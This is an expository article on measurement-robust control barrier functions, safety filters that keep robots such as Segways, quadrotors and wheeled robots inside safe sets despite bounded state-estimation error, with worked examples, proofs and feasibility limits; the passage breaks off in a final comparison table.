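# Measurement-robust control barrier functions: safety filters that allow for a known bound on state-estimation error

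## What is a barrier-function safety filter, and how does estimation error defeat it?

A safety filter is software that sits between a machine's ordinary controller and its motors. It passes safe commands through unchanged and makes the smallest change it can to any command that would take the machine somewhere unsafe. One popular kind of filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Engineers have built such filters for cruise control, lane keeping, quadrotors, walking robots and groups of robots.

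The theory behind barrier-function safety filters assumes that the filter receives the machine's true state, including its position, speed and angles. Real machines have only estimates of these, computed from cameras, wheel encoders and inertial sensors, and these estimates contain errors. Measurement-robust control barrier functions, which Dean, Taylor and colleagues introduced in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), make the filter stricter by an amount that depends on how wrong the estimate could be.

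### The barrier condition

The theory covers machines whose motion obeys an equation of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, a list of numbers, and ẋ is its rate of change. The input u is the controller's command, such as a torque or a speed. The term f(x), called the drift, describes what the machine does when the input is zero. For example, a falling pendulum keeps falling. The term g(x) describes how strongly, and in which direction, each input pushes the state. Control theorists call these dynamics control-affine because the input enters only through multiplication by g(x), even though f and g can be complicated functions of the state.

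The designer then picks a function h and defines the machine as safe wherever h(x) ≥ 0. These states form the safe set, whose boundary is where h(x) = 0. For adaptive cruise control, *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the smallest acceptable time between the two cars. This function is nonnegative when the gap is at least the distance the follower travels in time τ at its current speed.

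A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it. In this literature, "safe" means only that, so a system can be safe without doing its task.

Whether the machine stays in the set depends on how h changes as it moves. By the chain rule,

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

The two quantities on the right are Lie derivatives, the rates of change of h along f and along g. L_f h is the rate at which the safety margin would change with no input, and L_g h is how much each unit of input changes that rate. If L_g h is zero at some state, the input has no immediate effect on safety there, so the drift itself must be safe.

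In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that, for a system without inputs, invariance requires that h not be decreasing at the boundary. His theorem places no condition on the interior, but a controller that ignores the boundary until the system reaches it has to change its command abruptly. Work on "barrier certificates" in the 2000s required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. This is safe but too strict, because a robot could never move towards a wall, however distant.

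Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted a condition between the two:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The left side of the condition is the rate at which the margin h changes under input u, and the right side, −α(h), limits how fast the margin can decline. Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the margin may shrink quickly. The permitted rate of decline falls as the system nears the boundary and is zero at the boundary. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −h, so the margin decays no faster than h(0)e^(−t) and never reaches zero in finite time. A steeper α lets the machine brake later and harder.

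A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in question, some permitted input satisfies this inequality. If h is a control barrier function and its gradient does not vanish anywhere on the boundary, then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose inputs satisfy the inequality makes the safe set forward invariant. This theorem gives the method its value. To prove it, we use the fact that h = 0 at the boundary, so α(h) = 0 and the inequality gives ḣ ≥ 0. Forward invariance then follows from Nagumo's theorem.

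The word "Lipschitz" will come up often. A function φ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that moving its argument by some distance never changes its value by more than L times that distance:

‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its value can change. In the theorem, the requirement rules out controllers whose output jumps and ensures that each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory. Lipschitz constants also let us convert the size of an error in the state into a limit on the error in anything computed from that state.

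The barrier condition is not very restrictive in principle. Ames and colleagues point out in their 2019 overview that if the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α. By the same theorem, if h also satisfies the condition in a region around the safe set, controllers that enforce it pull the system back when noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

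### From condition to filter

At a given state, L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are just numbers, and the condition is a linear inequality in u. It cuts the space of possible inputs in two, with acceptable inputs on one side. The filter takes the command k_d(x) that the ordinary controller wants and solves

minimise ‖u − k_d(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve hundreds of times a second. With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has an explicit formula. The desired command k_d leaves slack c = L_f h + L_g h k_d + α(h). If c is zero or positive, the filter passes k_d through unchanged. If c is negative, the filter moves the command the shortest distance to the edge of the acceptable region, which gives u = k_d − c·(L_g h)ᵀ/‖L_g h‖².

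A toy case shows all of this at once. A robot moves along a line, and its controller commands its speed directly, so ẋ = u. A wall stands at 2 m. Take h = 2 − x and α(h) = h. There is no drift, so L_f h = 0. Moving forward at 1 m/s shrinks the margin at 1 m/s, so L_g h = −1. The barrier condition becomes −u ≥ −(2 − x), or

u ≤ 2 − x.

The filter keeps the robot's speed in metres per second from exceeding its distance to the wall in metres. If an operator asks for a steady 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1 m from the wall, then slows it smoothly. The robot creeps towards the wall, which is at the 2 m mark, and never passes it.

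### What goes wrong with an estimate

When the true position is unavailable, the filter has to use an estimate. In the general setting that Dean and colleagues describe, the machine receives a measurement, such as a camera image, and software converts it into a state estimate x̂ = x + e, where x is the true state and e is the unknown estimation error. A badly calibrated camera or a learned vision model with a gap in its training data can be wrong in the same direction every time the robot visits the same place, and such an error does not average out over time as random jitter would.

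The obvious thing to do is to run the filter on x̂ as if it were x. For the robot at the wall the rule is then u ≤ 2 − x̂. Suppose the estimate always reads 0.4 m short, so that e = −0.4 m. Written in terms of the true position, the rule the robot actually obeys is u ≤ 2.4 − x. The filter is doing its job flawlessly for a wall that stands at 2.4 m. With a requested speed of 1 m/s and a start at x = 0, the run goes like this:

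| Time (s) | True position x (m) | Estimate x̂ (m) | Speed (m/s) | h(x̂) | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| at rest | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

The robot reaches the wall at 0.4 m/s, with an estimated 40 cm still to spare. The toy model has no collision physics, so the robot carries on to 2.4 m. Throughout the run, h(x̂) stays non-negative, so an engineer reading the robot's logs would find no violation.

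The filter keeps h(x̂) ≥ 0, but this alone doesn't guarantee that h(x) ≥ 0. That guarantee requires a bound on the error e, which the ordinary filter doesn't include. In general, the filter can't even guarantee h(x̂) ≥ 0. It can in the example because the error is constant, so the estimate moves exactly as the robot does. But many estimators also correct the estimate as new measurements arrive. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes the estimate's motion as f(x̂) + g(x̂)u plus a correction term, and a filter that leaves out this term can fail to keep h(x̂) ≥ 0.

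The filter's pull back to safety, which helps after a shove or a gust of wind, doesn't help here either, because it acts on the estimate. If someone placed the robot at 2.2 m, the estimate would be 1.8 m and the filter would let the robot roll forward.

Safety at the true state x requires L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, but the filter checks this condition at the estimate x̂. In a general system, the drift term L_f h, the effect of the input L_g h, and the permitted rate of decline α(h) can all differ between the two states. In the wall example, the first two are the same everywhere and only the third is off, by exactly 0.4. The mismatch in L_g h is multiplied by the size of the input, so a large command makes it worse. Lipschitz constants limit each mismatch to a multiple of the estimation error, and the measurement-robust condition subtracts enough to cover all three for any error up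 to an assumed bound ε.

### The failure on real and simulated machines

The numbers in the wall example come from *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), in which Cosner, Singletary and colleagues drove a modified Segway towards a line at 2 m, with h = 2 − x. Their filter was a more elaborate version of the one above, which also checks that a pre-planned balancing manoeuvre would keep the machine safe from its present state. In simulation, they subtracted 0.4 m from the true position and requested a speed of 1 m/s. Without a margin for error, the Segway's true state left the safe set after 3 seconds. On the physical machine, the error came from a commercial tracking camera. The Segway left the safe set at 6.7 seconds, although its estimated state stayed inside.

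How often this happens depends heavily on the direction of the error. If the toy robot's estimate had been 0.4 m too high, the robot would have stopped at 1.6 m, which is inconvenient but safe. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) deliberately tested the unsafe direction. They simulated a wheeled robot following a path that strayed outside a corridor, and shifted every component of the estimate so that the robot appeared further inside the safe set than it was. The ordinary filter failed at an error level of only 0.1, in a corridor that extends 1 unit to either side of its centre line.

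Random errors do less harm. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle 0.25 m in radius, with 1,000 flights at each error level and a fixed random bias in each flight. With the ordinary filter, 0.1% of flights were unsafe at error level 0.1 and 17.7% at level 0.3. Without a filter, the figures were 100% and 81.9%. A filter using poor estimates is therefore still much safer than none, but it no longer guarantees safety, and testing only at the lower error level could easily have missed the problem.

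The same team tested the ordinary filter on a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its onboard position estimate. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the experimenters added a sideways bias of 15 cm. It completed seven of ten trials without a collision. At the first obstacle, the sideways bias caused the failure: the position estimate put the robot on the wrong side of the obstacle, so the filter corrected too little. At the second, the bias alone would have steered the robot clear, but by then the robot had walked much further than it estimated, and it hit the obstacle because of this accumulated drift. Ten trials are too few to determine a failure rate, but they show that two ordinary sources of error can each defeat the filter in a different way.

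Estimation error differs from model error, where f or g is wrong, and from actuator disturbances, where the motors deliver something other than the commanded u. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026) deals with a case of model error, unknown parameters, by estimating them while the machine runs. The categories can overlap. Nanayakkara and colleagues, for example, treat a wrong estimate as a kind of actuator disturbance, since the machine receives the command k(x̂) instead of k(x). But most methods for model error and actuator disturbances assume that the filter has access to the true state, which it lacks when the estimate is wrong.

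## How does the measurement-robust condition absorb a known error?

A filter that receives only a state estimate can still be safe if the estimation error is always small. When the error is at most ε, the true state lies in a ball of radius ε around the estimate. An input that satisfies the barrier condition at every state in that ball also satisfies it at the true state. Measurement-robust control barrier functions (MR-CBFs) are a way to find such inputs with little computation.

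### One input for every possible state

The sensor turns the state x into a measurement y = p(x). When the measurement is a camera image, the designer usually has no formula for p. Dean and colleagues assume that an exact decoder q exists, with q(p(x)) = x, but the machine runs only an approximation q̂, which gives the estimate x̂ = q̂(y) = x + e(x). The designer doesn't know the error e(x) at any particular state, only that its length never exceeds a bound ε(y). This bound can vary with the measurement, so it could be larger for a dark image than for a bright one, but the examples here use a constant ε.

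Now collect the terms of the barrier condition into one function:

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)).

Input u satisfies the condition at state x when c(x, u) is zero or positive. The ideal requirement is that some single input u gives c(x, u) ≥ 0 for every state x consistent with the measurement. Dean and colleagues write this as

sup_u inf_x c(x, u) ≥ 0,

where x ranges over the consistent states. The order matters, because the filter has to commit to an input before anyone knows which state is the true one. It isn't enough for each possible state to have a safe input of its own. If a robot could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of a pillar's centre, then swerving left is safe in one case and swerving right in the other, and neither may be safe in both.

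This requirement is hard to compute with because it imposes a separate linear inequality in u for each of the infinitely many states in the ball. To check even one candidate input, a computer must find the lowest value of c over the ball, and c can have many local minima as a function of the state. The filter would have to repeat that search for every input it tests, hundreds of times a second. The designer also has to verify in advance that a suitable input always exists, which is difficult for an arbitrary h. The ordinary filter is fast because its optimisation problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the global one. Dean and colleagues note that it may not be possible to include the ideal requirement in a convex problem.

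### Replacing the search with a margin

Their solution is to evaluate c only at the estimate and then subtract the most that c could lose between the estimate and the true state. This is where the Lipschitz constants come in. Write 𝔏 for a Lipschitz constant, with the function it belongs to as a subscript, and α∘h for the function that applies h and then α. The two states are at most ε apart, so:

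- the drift term changes by at most ε𝔏_{L_f h};
- the permitted rate of decline, α(h), changes by at most ε𝔏_{α∘h};
- the input term changes by (L_g h(x) − L_g h(x̂))u, which is at most ε𝔏_{L_g h}‖u‖ in size.

The third bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths), so the change is at most ‖L_g h(x) − L_g h(x̂)‖ times ‖u‖. The Lipschitz constant then limits the first factor to ε𝔏_{L_g h}.

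Subtracting all three from the barrier condition at the estimate gives the measurement-robust condition:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(𝔏_{L_f h} + 𝔏_{α∘h} + 𝔏_{L_g h}‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

A function h is an MR-CBF if, at every estimate that can arise while the true state is in the safe set, some input satisfies this condition with strict inequality. Dean and colleagues state the definition slightly more generally, with a penalty a + b‖u‖ for any nonnegative a and b that may depend on the measurement. To cover an error of size ε, they set a = ε(𝔏_{L_f h} + 𝔏_{α∘h}) and b = ε𝔏_{L_g h}. (One line in the paper's appendix has these two the wrong way round.)

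Their main theorem is that if h is an MR-CBF with these values of a and b, any locally Lipschitz controller whose inputs satisfy the condition makes the safe set forward invariant for the true state. The proof is short. Take any true state x in the safe set, let x̂ be its estimate, and let u be the input the controller chooses. Then

c(x, u) = c(x̂, u) + [c(x, u) − c(x̂, u)]
≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(𝔏_{L_f h} + 𝔏_{α∘h} + 𝔏_{L_g h}‖u‖)
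≥ 0.

The first inequality combines the three bounds above, and the second is the measurement-robust condition. So u satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at the true state, even though the filter never evaluates anything there. This holds for every x in the safe set, so the standard barrier theorem guarantees that a system starting in the safe set stays there.

The margin is sufficient but often larger than necessary, because it adds up three worst cases that may occur at three different states, and the true state can be only one of them. Rober and colleagues call filters of this type "point-based" because they check a tightened condition at one point. "Set-based" filters instead look for an input that is safe across the whole set of possible states.

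### The wall example with a margin

For the robot approaching a wall at 2 m, the constants are easy to find. There is no drift, so 𝔏_{L_f h} = 0. L_g h is −1 everywhere, so 𝔏_{L_g h} = 0 as well. The remaining function is α(h(x)) = 2 − x, which changes by 1 for each metre, so 𝔏_{α∘h} = 1. With ε = 0.4 the condition becomes −u − 0.4 ≥ −(2 − x̂), or

u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4.

If the estimate reads 0.4 m short, then x̂ = x − 0.4, and the rule in terms of the true position is u ≤ 2 − x. This is exactly the rule that a robot with perfect sensors would follow. With a requested speed of 1 m/s, the run now looks like this:

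| Time (s) | True position x (m) | Estimate x̂ (m) | Speed (m/s) | h(x̂) | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.63 | 1.23 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 4.0 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| at rest | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The robot stops at exactly 2.0 m, whereas the ordinary filter let it reach 2.4 m. The margin is no larger than necessary in this case, because the worst possible state is always 0.4 m closer to the wall than the estimate. Solving the ideal requirement directly gives the same rule.

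These numbers come from a Segway simulation in which Cosner and colleagues found that the margin kept both the true and the estimated state inside the safe set. Dean and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on a simulated Segway whose safe set limited how far it leaned and how fast it tipped. They subtracted 0.2 from the measured pitch angle and set ε = 0.2. From the same starting point, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust filter.

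### Why larger inputs need a larger margin

The wall example leaves out the term with ‖u‖ because forward is the same direction wherever the robot is. Suppose instead that a robot moves in two dimensions, on a floor around a round pillar of radius 1 m, with its velocity u as the input. Let h be the distance from the robot to the pillar's surface, and keep α(h) = h. Then L_g h is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the pillar's centre towards the robot. If the estimate of the robot's position is wrong, the arrow's direction can be wrong too.

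Outside the pillar, the arrow's Lipschitz constant is 1, and so is that of α∘h. Write n̂ for the arrow at the estimated position and d̂ for the estimated distance to the surface. With ε = 0.4, the condition is

n̂·u ≥ −(d̂ − 0.4) + 0.4‖u‖.

Say the robot's estimated distance from the pillar is 1 m. The ordinary filter would let it drive straight at the pillar at up to 1 m/s and would not limit sideways motion, which doesn't immediately change the distance. The measurement-robust filter limits the approach speed to 0.43 m/s and the sideways speed to 1.5 m/s. It limits sideways speed because, if the robot is wrong about where the pillar is, some of its "sideways" motion may really be towards it. The Lipschitz bound allows for up to 0.4 m/s of approach for each 1 m/s of sideways speed. At 1.5 m/s this comes to 0.6 m/s, the fastest approach allowed for a robot that may be only 0.6 m from the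 surface.

A fixed margin couldn't cover a directional error, because the same error does more harm at higher speed. Rober and colleagues isolate this effect by analyzing a filter they designed, which allows for the worst case in the drift and in α(h) but evaluates L_g h only at the estimate. As long as the error bound holds, any violation of the barrier condition under that filter must come from the mismatch [L_g h(x) − L_g h(x̂)]u.

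The penalty also changes what a strong input can achieve. An input of size r in the most helpful direction raises the left side of the condition by r(‖L_g h(x̂)‖ − b). If ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ is greater than b, a large enough input can satisfy the condition, provided that inputs have no limits. Otherwise, a larger input adds at least as much uncertainty as protection, so the best input is zero and the drift must be safe by itself, with a margin of a. An ordinary barrier function needs safe drift only where L_g h is zero. The region where the drift must be safe by itself therefore grows with the assumed error, and past a certain error h is no longer an MR-CBF.

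### The filter as a cone program

The measurement-robust filter makes the smallest change to the desired command that satisfies the new condition:

minimise ½‖u − k_d(x̂)‖² subject to b‖u‖ ≤ L_g h(x̂)u + m,

where m = L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)) − a collects everything that doesn't depend on the input. The ordinary constraint is linear in u. This one isn't, because ‖u‖ is a length, a square root of a sum of squares.

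The constraint still has a standard form, called a second-order cone constraint. A second-order cone is the set of pairs (t, v) of a number t and a vector v with t ≥ ‖v‖. When v has two components, the set is shaped like an ice-cream cone standing on its tip. The constraint requires the pair with t = L_g h(x̂)u + m and v = bu to lie in such a cone. Both entries are linear in u, so the permitted inputs form a convex set. Rewriting the quadratic cost with a second cone and an extra variable turns the whole problem into a second-order cone program.

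When the estimated distance from the pillar is 0.4 m, m is zero and the condition reduces to n̂·u ≥ 0.4‖u‖, so the robot may only move within about 66° of straight away from the pillar. An ordinary filter would allow any direction within 90° if the estimate placed the robot right at the surface. Further out, the edge of the permitted set is one branch of a hyperbola, and the set includes some motion towards the pillar.

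Uncertainty in the dynamics and the barrier function leads to a cone constraint with the same structure, as Mestres and Cortes (2023) show in *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty*. In both cases, an error in whatever multiplies u produces an uncertainty proportional to ‖u‖. If L_g h is constant, as in the wall example, b is zero and the filter is again an ordinary quadratic program. With a single input, ‖u‖ is |u|, and two linear constraints can replace the cone.

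Cone programs take more computation than quadratic programs, but small ones can be solved fast enough for use on real machines. Cosner and colleagues solved theirs 250 times a second on the Segway's onboard computer. Their program had five variables, four linear constraints and six cone constraints, several of which came from the pre-planned balancing manoeuvre that their filter also checks.

### What a slack variable does to the guarantee

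When no input satisfies the condition, the program has no solution and the filter has no command to send. To avoid this, engineers often add a slack variable s, which lets the filter miss the condition at a price:

minimise ½‖u − k_d(x̂)‖² + ws² subject to L_g h(x̂)u + m − b‖u‖ ≥ −s.

The weight w is large so that the solver uses little slack. This version always has a solution, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not necessarily enforce" the safety constraint.

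How much safety is lost depends on how large s becomes. Dean and colleagues cite a result here from *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020). Projection-to-state safety means that a disturbed system stays in an enlarged safe set, whose size depends on how much the disturbance affects ḣ. If s never exceeds some value s̄, the same proof as before shows that the true state satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) − s̄. If α(h) = kh, then ḣ ≥ 0 when h has fallen to −s̄/k, so h can't fall any further. For the robot at the wall, k = 1, and a slack of up to 0.1 m/s could let it go up to 10 cm too far. The Lipschitz constants and the error bound must also hold in that extra strip.

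The solver chooses s as the machine runs, so the designer doesn't automatically have a limit s̄ on it in advance. Taylor and colleagues, who were studying model error, measured the largest disturbance along a completed Segway run, and the limit on h they calculated applied to that run. A designer who wants a guarantee beforehand has to prove a limit on s.

The other catch is that a quadratic penalty is very small for small amounts of slack, so the solver uses some whenever the constraint conflicts with the desired command, even if it could satisfy the constraint exactly. In the wall example, with w = 50, a requested speed of 1 m/s and the estimate still reading 0.4 m short, setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the robot stops at x̂ = 1.61 m, which is a true position of 2.01 m. The one-centimetre overshoot hardly matters here, but a command that satisfied the constraint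 was available and would have stopped the robot in time. Increasing w reduces the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

- a single measurement determines the state uniquely;
- the error is a fixed function of the state;
- the error never exceeds ε anywhere in the safe set;
- the designer has valid Lipschitz constants;
- some input satisfies the tightened condition throughout the safe set;
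- the controller is locally Lipschitz.

Requiring each measurement to correspond to a unique state is demanding. A photograph of a Segway shows where it is and how far it leans, but not how fast it is moving. In the camera test that Dean and colleagues ran, the learned model estimated only position and pitch angle. Agrawal and Panagou (2022) object in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* that in many safety-critical systems no function can recover the state from one measurement, which limits where the method applies. The proof never uses the exact decoder q directly, but if two states 2 m apart give the same measurement, any estimate must be at least 1 m wrong for one of them, so ε must be at least 1 m.

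The second assumption rules out random sensor noise, since the same state must always produce the same error. It also rules out an estimate that depends on the machine's history, like a position obtained by adding up wheel rotations.

This restriction matters less than uniqueness does. The inequalities in the proof use only the size of the error at each moment, whatever its cause. The fixed function makes the command depend on the true state alone, so that the standard barrier theorem applies directly. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe the method as making no assumptions about how the estimate arises, which fits these inequalities. Agrawal and Panagou describe it as a method for noiseless sensors, which fits the theorem as stated. An engineer with noisy sensors can keep the margin, but needs an invariance theorem for systems whose commands depend on time as well as on the state.

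Valid Lipschitz constants are harder to find outside toy examples. For the simulated Segway, Dean and colleagues evaluated the functions on a grid of states around the balance point and took the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points. Cosner and colleagues found some constants by inspecting the dynamics, and others by sampling states in simulation and taking the largest numerical gradient. They list better methods as future work.

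Sampling can understate a Lipschitz constant but never overstate it (apart from numerical error), because the slope between any two points is at most the constant. For example, sin(10x) has a Lipschitz constant of 10, but a grid with a spacing of 0.2 gives at most 8.4. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out more generally that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every point, since the constant is the largest slope over the entire space. The filter multiplies each constant by the error bound ε, so setting every constant 20% too low has the same effect as setting ε 20% too low. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiments, though they show that the filter works in the situations tested.

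The theorem also has a small gap, because it assumes the constants hold only on the safe set, and an estimate can fall outside that set while the true state is inside. For example, if the robot is touching the pillar and its estimated position is about 8 cm inside the pillar, the arrow L_g h can be off by 0.409, slightly more than the 0.4 that the constant allows. Computing the constants on the safe set enlarged by ε fixes this.

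Dean and colleagues couldn't prove that their cone program meets the requirement that the controller be Lipschitz, because ‖u‖ has a kink at zero and the existing proofs for quadratic programs need smooth constraints. Agrawal and Panagou still listed this as unproved in 2022. A year later, Mestres and Cortes gave conditions for cone programs in general. If the functions in the constraints are twice continuously differentiable and some input satisfies every constraint strictly, then the command changes at most in proportion to the distance from any given state. To get the full local Lipschitz property, they also require the gradients of the constraints that are active at the solution to be linearly independent, and they cite an older counterexample to show that this extra condition is necessary in general. Dean and colleagues did prove that the version with a slack variable is locally Lipschitz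 as long as ε is never zero.

The remaining two assumptions concern the size of the error. A valid control barrier function may fail to be an MR-CBF, and Rober and colleagues warn that MR-CBFs can become difficult or impossible to find as the error grows. The definition also ignores the limits that real motors place on the input. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the MR-CBF theory offers no guarantee if a designer makes the condition solvable again by assuming an ε smaller than the true one, because the proof needs the true state to lie within ε of the estimate.

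## How quickly does caution grow with the assumed error?

The measurement-robust condition subtracts a margin proportional to ε, so doubling the assumed error doubles the margin. The distance the machine keeps from a boundary usually grows in proportion to ε too, but the protection available from its inputs can run out, and past a certain ε the filter has no permitted command for some estimates. Some of this caution is unavoidable because the machine's exact state is unknown. The rest comes from the way the Lipschitz constants bound the error.

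### Lost space

With ε = 0.4 m, the robot approaching the wall at 2 m stops when its estimated position is 1.6 m. Its true position is then between 1.2 m and 2.0 m, so it can stop up to 0.8 m (2ε) short of the wall. Half of that distance is the margin. The other half comes from estimation error, and the ordinary filter would also stop the robot 0.4 m early if the estimate were 0.4 m too high. A filter that has only this estimate can't safely let the robot go further, because at an estimate of 1.6 m the robot may already be touching the wall.

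Now put a point-sized robot between two walls 1 m apart, and let x be its distance from the left wall. There are two barrier functions, x and 1 − x. With α(h) = h, the measurement-robust conditions are

u ≥ −(x̂ − ε) and u ≤ 1 − x̂ − ε.

The estimate can come to rest anywhere from ε to 1 − ε, a strip 1 − 2ε wide. The strip is 40 cm wide at ε = 0.3 m and narrows to the centre line at 0.5 m. Above 0.5 m, the lower limit on u exceeds the upper limit at every estimated position, so the filter has no solution anywhere in the corridor. Neither wall would cause this by itself. Dean and colleagues derived a joint limit on the error for two opposing boundaries, for a Segway that could tip either way, and their formula also gives 0.5 m here.

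A robot with an error bound of 0.6 m can still stay safe by standing still. The two conditions conflict only because the margin also covers positions beyond the walls, where the robot can't be if it started in the corridor and has stayed safe so far. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) points out that the barrier condition needs to hold only at the possible states inside the safe set. Under that rule, when the estimate is 0.5 m and ε = 0.6 m, the only permitted speed is zero, so the robot is safe but can't move until its estimate changes.

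The lost space can also be much larger than the sensor error justifies. Suppose the single-wall filter uses α(h) = h² instead of α(h) = h. Over distances of up to 2 m, the slope of h² reaches 4, so the margin becomes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The robot now stops where h(x̂)² = 1.6, an estimated 1.26 m from the wall, although 0.4 m would have been enough. The margin is this large because a single Lipschitz constant applies the slope of 4 everywhere, even though h² is that steep only at 2 m from the wall.

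### Lost control authority

The table shows the robot's speed limits at an estimated distance of 1 m from the surface of a round pillar of radius 1 m. "Necessary" is the limit a filter would impose if it checked the barrier condition separately at every possible position.

| ε (m) | Towards pillar, MR-CBF (m/s) | Towards pillar, necessary (m/s) | Sideways, MR-CBF (m/s) | Sideways, necessary (m/s) |
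|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

The MR-CBF's limits are (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) towards the pillar and (1 − ε)/ε sideways. The excess caution is mostly sideways, because the position where the robot is closest to the pillar differs from the position where it is most wrong about the pillar's direction.

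The penalty on ‖u‖ also weakens corrective commands. For this pillar, a well-aimed input of size r improves the condition by only r(1 − ε). A correction that would require 1 m/s with perfect sensing requires 1.25 m/s at ε = 0.2 m and 5 m/s at ε = 0.8 m. No speed is enough at ε = 1 m, and real motors would reach their limits well before ε grew that large.

Thin obstacles are worse. For a pillar of radius R, the arrow L_g h has a Lipschitz constant of 1/R, because a small sideways step turns the arrow further when the robot is close to the centre. Once ε reaches R, no input can help satisfy the condition. For a pillar with a radius of 25 cm and an error bound of 50 cm, the condition is n̂·u ≥ −(d̂ − 0.5) + 2‖u‖, which limits even the robot's speed directly away from the pillar to d̂ − 0.5 metres per second. At an estimated distance of 50 cm the robot must stand still, and any closer there is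 no solution. But at that estimated distance, the true direction of the pillar differs from the estimated one by at most 42°, so backing straight away would increase the robot's distance from the pillar wherever it really was.

### The feasibility threshold

Dean and colleagues worked out exactly how much error the condition can tolerate when inputs have no limits. At a given estimate, a large enough input works if ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ is greater than ε𝔏_{L_g h}. Otherwise the drift has to meet the condition by itself:

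L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)) > ε(𝔏_{L_f h} + 𝔏_{α∘h}).

Solving each inequality for ε, and noting that either one is enough, gives

ε < max{ ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ / 𝔏_{L_g h}, (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (𝔏_{L_f h} + 𝔏_{α∘h}) }.

This inequality must hold at every estimate that can arise, so the worst estimate limits how much error the machine can tolerate. An ordinary control barrier function has positive slack, L_f h + α(h), wherever L_g h is zero, which makes the right-hand side positive everywhere. If the states in question form a closed and bounded set, the right-hand side also stays above some positive number. A valid barrier function then tolerates some error, but it may not tolerate as much as the machine's sensors produce, in which case it is a CBF but not an MR-CBF.

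This formula depends on the state estimates, and a designer may not know in advance which estimates the sensor will produce. The designer does know the safe set, so Dean and colleagues restated the threshold for true states. The estimate is within ε of the true state, so ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ could be smaller than ‖L_g h(x)‖ by as much as ε𝔏_{L_g h}. To be sure that ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ exceeds ε𝔏_{L_g h}, the designer needs ‖L_g h(x)‖ to exceed 2ε𝔏_{L_g h}. The same argument applies to the slack, so both denominators double. The error is counted twice because the estimate can differ from the true state, and the filter then guards against every state around that estimate. The stricter test is sufficient but not necessary.

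A small system from Nanayakkara and colleagues makes it possible to compare these limits. Its dynamics are ẋ = x + u, with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, so the safe set runs from −1 to 1. The drift pushes the state away from zero, and the input has to push it back. The barrier condition is

1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

Near x̂ = 0, the true state may be on either side of zero. An input that helps on one side does harm on the other, so the best input at x̂ = 0 is zero, and the condition then holds only while |x| ≤ 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. This limit applies to any filter that enforces the condition at every possible state.

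The MR-CBF reaches its limit at a much smaller assumed error. Over the safe set, the Lipschitz constants are 4 for L_f h, 2 for α∘h and 2 for L_g h. The two terms in the threshold are then |x̂| and (1 − 3x̂²)/6. The larger term is smallest where the two are equal, at |x̂| = 0.155.

| How the designer checks the condition | Largest tolerable ε |
|---|---|
| At every possible state | 0.577 |
| With Lipschitz constants recalculated around each estimate | 0.258 |
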